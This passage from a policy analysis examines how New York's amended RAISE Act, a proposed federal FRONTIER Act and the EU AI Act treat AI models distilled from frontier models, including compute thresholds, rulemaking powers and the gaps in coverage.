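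The loss is much greater for companies that train on someone else's frontier model. According to Bores, they were the reason for the clause, but the amended text covers them only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves. A well-funded company could distil a series of leading models, spend hundreds of millions of dollars in total and have no obligations under the Act. The chemistry experiment described earlier, in which student models became more dangerous as their teachers improved, suggests that this gap will matter more as frontier models advance.

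Two facts make the loss of the distillation clause less significant. Most of the companies accused of large-scale distillation in 2026 are in China, where New York would have struggled to enforce any judgment. The duties have also become lighter for every model. The amended law no longer bans deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so restoring the clause would subject a distilled model to framework, transparency and reporting rules but could not prevent its release.

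Still, the legislature could have gained most of the certainty and kept some of the coverage. It could have defined "smaller" by total parameters, limited the trigger to developers that train on their own models' output or knowingly use a frontier model, and set the student's threshold in operations instead of dollars. At the speed and price used earlier, a floor of 1.8 × 10^24 operations would have matched $5 million and removed the argument about cloud prices. But the definition would have differed from California's, which Hochul wanted to avoid.

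### Ways back through the state

The new article gives rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, whose Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the law. DIGIT may adopt regulations to implement the article "as needed" and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine both point out that California's law gives no comparable power to the agency that administers it.

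DIGIT probably can't use that power to restore the trigger. An agency can fill in details, but a rule that treated a model trained with 10^24 operations as a frontier model would contradict the statute's compute threshold. DIGIT could more safely explain how to count the compute used for a pruned model or by a teacher that runs during training. It could also try to require large frontier developers to report which models they have distilled from their frontier models, and whether they tested those models. Such a rule would give DIGIT information about student models without making those models subject to the law. It would not apply to a company that distils only other developers' models, because that company is not a frontier developer.

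DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule on distilled models by early December 2026. Its visible work so far concerns registration. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that registration would begin in November. A late-November compliance guide in the National Law Review describes an open registration portal, quarterly deadlines for summaries of internal risk assessments, and a new AI enforcement unit under the attorney general. The guide gives the definition of a frontier model as the legislature passed it.

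The office must also produce an annual report from 1 January 2028, with anonymised information about safety incidents and any changes to the law that it recommends. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both chambers and the senior members of two technology committees. It is the most direct official way to propose a new distillation clause, though the legislature would still have to pass one. The office may have little evidence to offer, because developers have no duty to report incidents involving student models outside the definition. It would have to rely on published research, voluntary disclosures or any extra reporting it had required by then.

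California could prompt a change sooner. Its Department of Technology is responsible for recommending updates to the definitions that New York copied. If California added distilled models, the goal of a common standard would become a reason for New York to restore them.

Another state bill, S10456, would strengthen the law without changing whom it covers. Gounardes introduced it in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026. It would require the office to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks by 1 July 2028, aimed at preventing unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The office would review the standards every year and update them as needed to reflect technical advances or gaps.

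Under such standards, the office could require a company's framework to address distillation. The company might have to test whether outsiders could use its model's harmless answers to train a dangerous student, as the signed text probably required. But S10456 does not change the definitions, so the student's developer would remain outside the law. The teacher's developer would have no power over a student that someone else had already trained.

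### The federal bill

The main federal proposal, Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, uses nearly the same definition of a frontier model as New York. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later modifications to a preceding foundation model. Its definition does not mention distillation. It covers the 400-billion-parameter student but not the 30-billion-parameter one.

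The pruned student's status is even less certain under the bill than in New York. The bill counts computation for a "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Cutting a network in half and retraining it changes the model itself but may not change how anyone deploys it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write regulations setting the boundary.

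The bill's test of company size is closer to New York's signed text because it includes spending. A large frontier developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Spending on distillation would count towards the $1 billion, which covers all training and fine-tuning. But the company would first have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company that trained only smaller student models would not be covered, however much it spent.

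The bill would also let an official in the Commerce Department raise that threshold by regulation, after considering advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, but not lower it. This conflicts with the concern behind the distillation clause. As developers learn to produce the same abilities with less computation, a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models, and a higher one misses even more. Congress would have to amend the law to cover student models.

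If the bill passed, New York might no longer be able to restore the clause. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the bill would preempt state law only on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Most of what a restored clause could require of a student model's developer would fall into those three categories. According to the commentary, the sponsor's summary lists the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would displace, along with the California law and a similar one in Illinois.

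### The European count

European law would treat the same student differently. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of New York's threshold. Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation toward that total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning.

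With 1.8 × 10^24 operations of its own, the 30-billion-parameter student is clearly a general-purpose model. Whether it passes the second threshold depends on how the teacher taught it:

| Teacher's contribution | Teacher's operations | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 written answers of 5,000 tokens each | 4 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Probabilities for all 10 trillion training tokens | 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^25 | Yes, if this work counts |

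The teacher's written answers are synthetic data in the ordinary sense, but there are too few of them here to affect the result. It is less clear whether its probabilities also count as synthetic data. The teacher adds them to existing text, so a developer could argue that it has generated labels rather than data. A regulator could reply that the recital covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release, and that improving those capabilities is the only reason to run the teacher.

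If the teacher's work counts, the student's developer would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuaded the Commission that the presumption should not apply to its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. New York's amended law gives DIGIT no such power, so a small student with dangerous abilities stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.
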